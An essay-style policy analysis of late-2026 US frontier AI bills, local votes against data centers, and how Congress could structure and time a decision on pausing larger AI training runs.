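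By early December, none of the three serious proposals on frontier AI had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
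| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for developers, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is what Leading the Future mainly wants Congress to do. So the debate did shift in under three months, but probably more because of alarm than because of the passage of time.

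Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government direct power to slow AI development, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the current pace, the length of tasks that models can do would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work. The bills will also lapse when this Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of the next Congress.

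President Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto one. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, so supporters would need many Republican votes. But his administration isn't against all oversight. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach to releases into law. They also write that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier companies to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A president can impose such a deadline quickly, but that president or a successor can also drop it.

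### Towns that have already voted

Local voters have acted much faster than Congress. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3 and sided against the data centers in 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved outright bans and four that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts. Some of the Ohio measures passed with over 70 percent of the vote, according to an organizer quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). In Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

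Several of these votes bind officials, which no national poll on AI does, though others, including some in Illinois, were only advisory. Residents worried about water, electricity bills, noise and land, all of which they could judge for themselves. Even a binding vote to accept or reject a data center doesn't settle whether a town accepts frontier AI or thinks superintelligence is too dangerous.

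Enough local refusals of data centers could still slow frontier AI. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45 percent of planned US data center capacity is in states likely to restrict data centers. Nobody would have chosen this slowdown as a policy, and companies could avoid part of it by building in other states or abroad.

Under a newly passed measure, one Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, so residents won't have to organize a petition each time. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on a moratorium that, as Stanciuc explains, would end only when the state had new laws on matters such as water use and property rights. Legislators have until mid-2027 to pass them in the coming session. If they miss that date, the moratorium could last for years without anyone voting to extend it, as the American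 ban on funding fetal research did.

### Tying the time to a decision

A deadline only helps if missing it has consequences, and those depend on what happens when Congress does nothing. Suppose a law pauses the training of larger models for a year, and the pause then expires unless Congress renews it. Opponents would only have to stall. A president who opposed the pause could also veto the renewal, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't change the law without sending the measure to the president. A third of either chamber, plus one member, could uphold the veto.

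If the law instead forbids such training until Congress approves it, supporters of the ban can keep it in place by stalling, and a president who wants to go faster can't use the veto to end it. A fixed term still guards against an endless pause but leaves the president a lot of power. Its supporters could make the first term run past the next presidential election, so that candidates would have to say what they would do when it expired.

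Congress has ways of making itself vote. Under "fast-track" trade laws, it agreed to vote on trade deals within a set time, without amendments and without a filibuster, the Senate tactic of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. A similar rule for AI would prevent party leaders from keeping the question from a vote, though either chamber could later change its rules. When Congress wanted to close military bases, it let an independent commission's list take effect unless both chambers voted it down within 45 days. That process produced decisions, and Congress never rejected a list. It would be a poor model for superintelligence, because members could let a commission authorize the technology without voting themselves.

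Voters would also need information that neither network of donors had paid for. Oregon tried one way of providing it in 2010, when about two dozen randomly chosen voters spent five days studying a ballot measure and wrote a page of findings and arguments for the pamphlet the state sends to every voter. In a survey experiment, people who read the panel's page on a criminal sentencing measure were much less likely to support it. The measure passed anyway, partly because many voters never read the page.

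A levy on AI companies could fund a national version, with an independent body choosing how to spend the money. It would pay for a citizens' panel, outside safety tests and an audit of what chatbots tell people about AI policy. The panel would have to publish its findings several weeks before the scheduled vote, so that people had time to question their representatives about them. The preparation might take six months to a year, so Congress would need to set the date of the vote when it began the slowdown.
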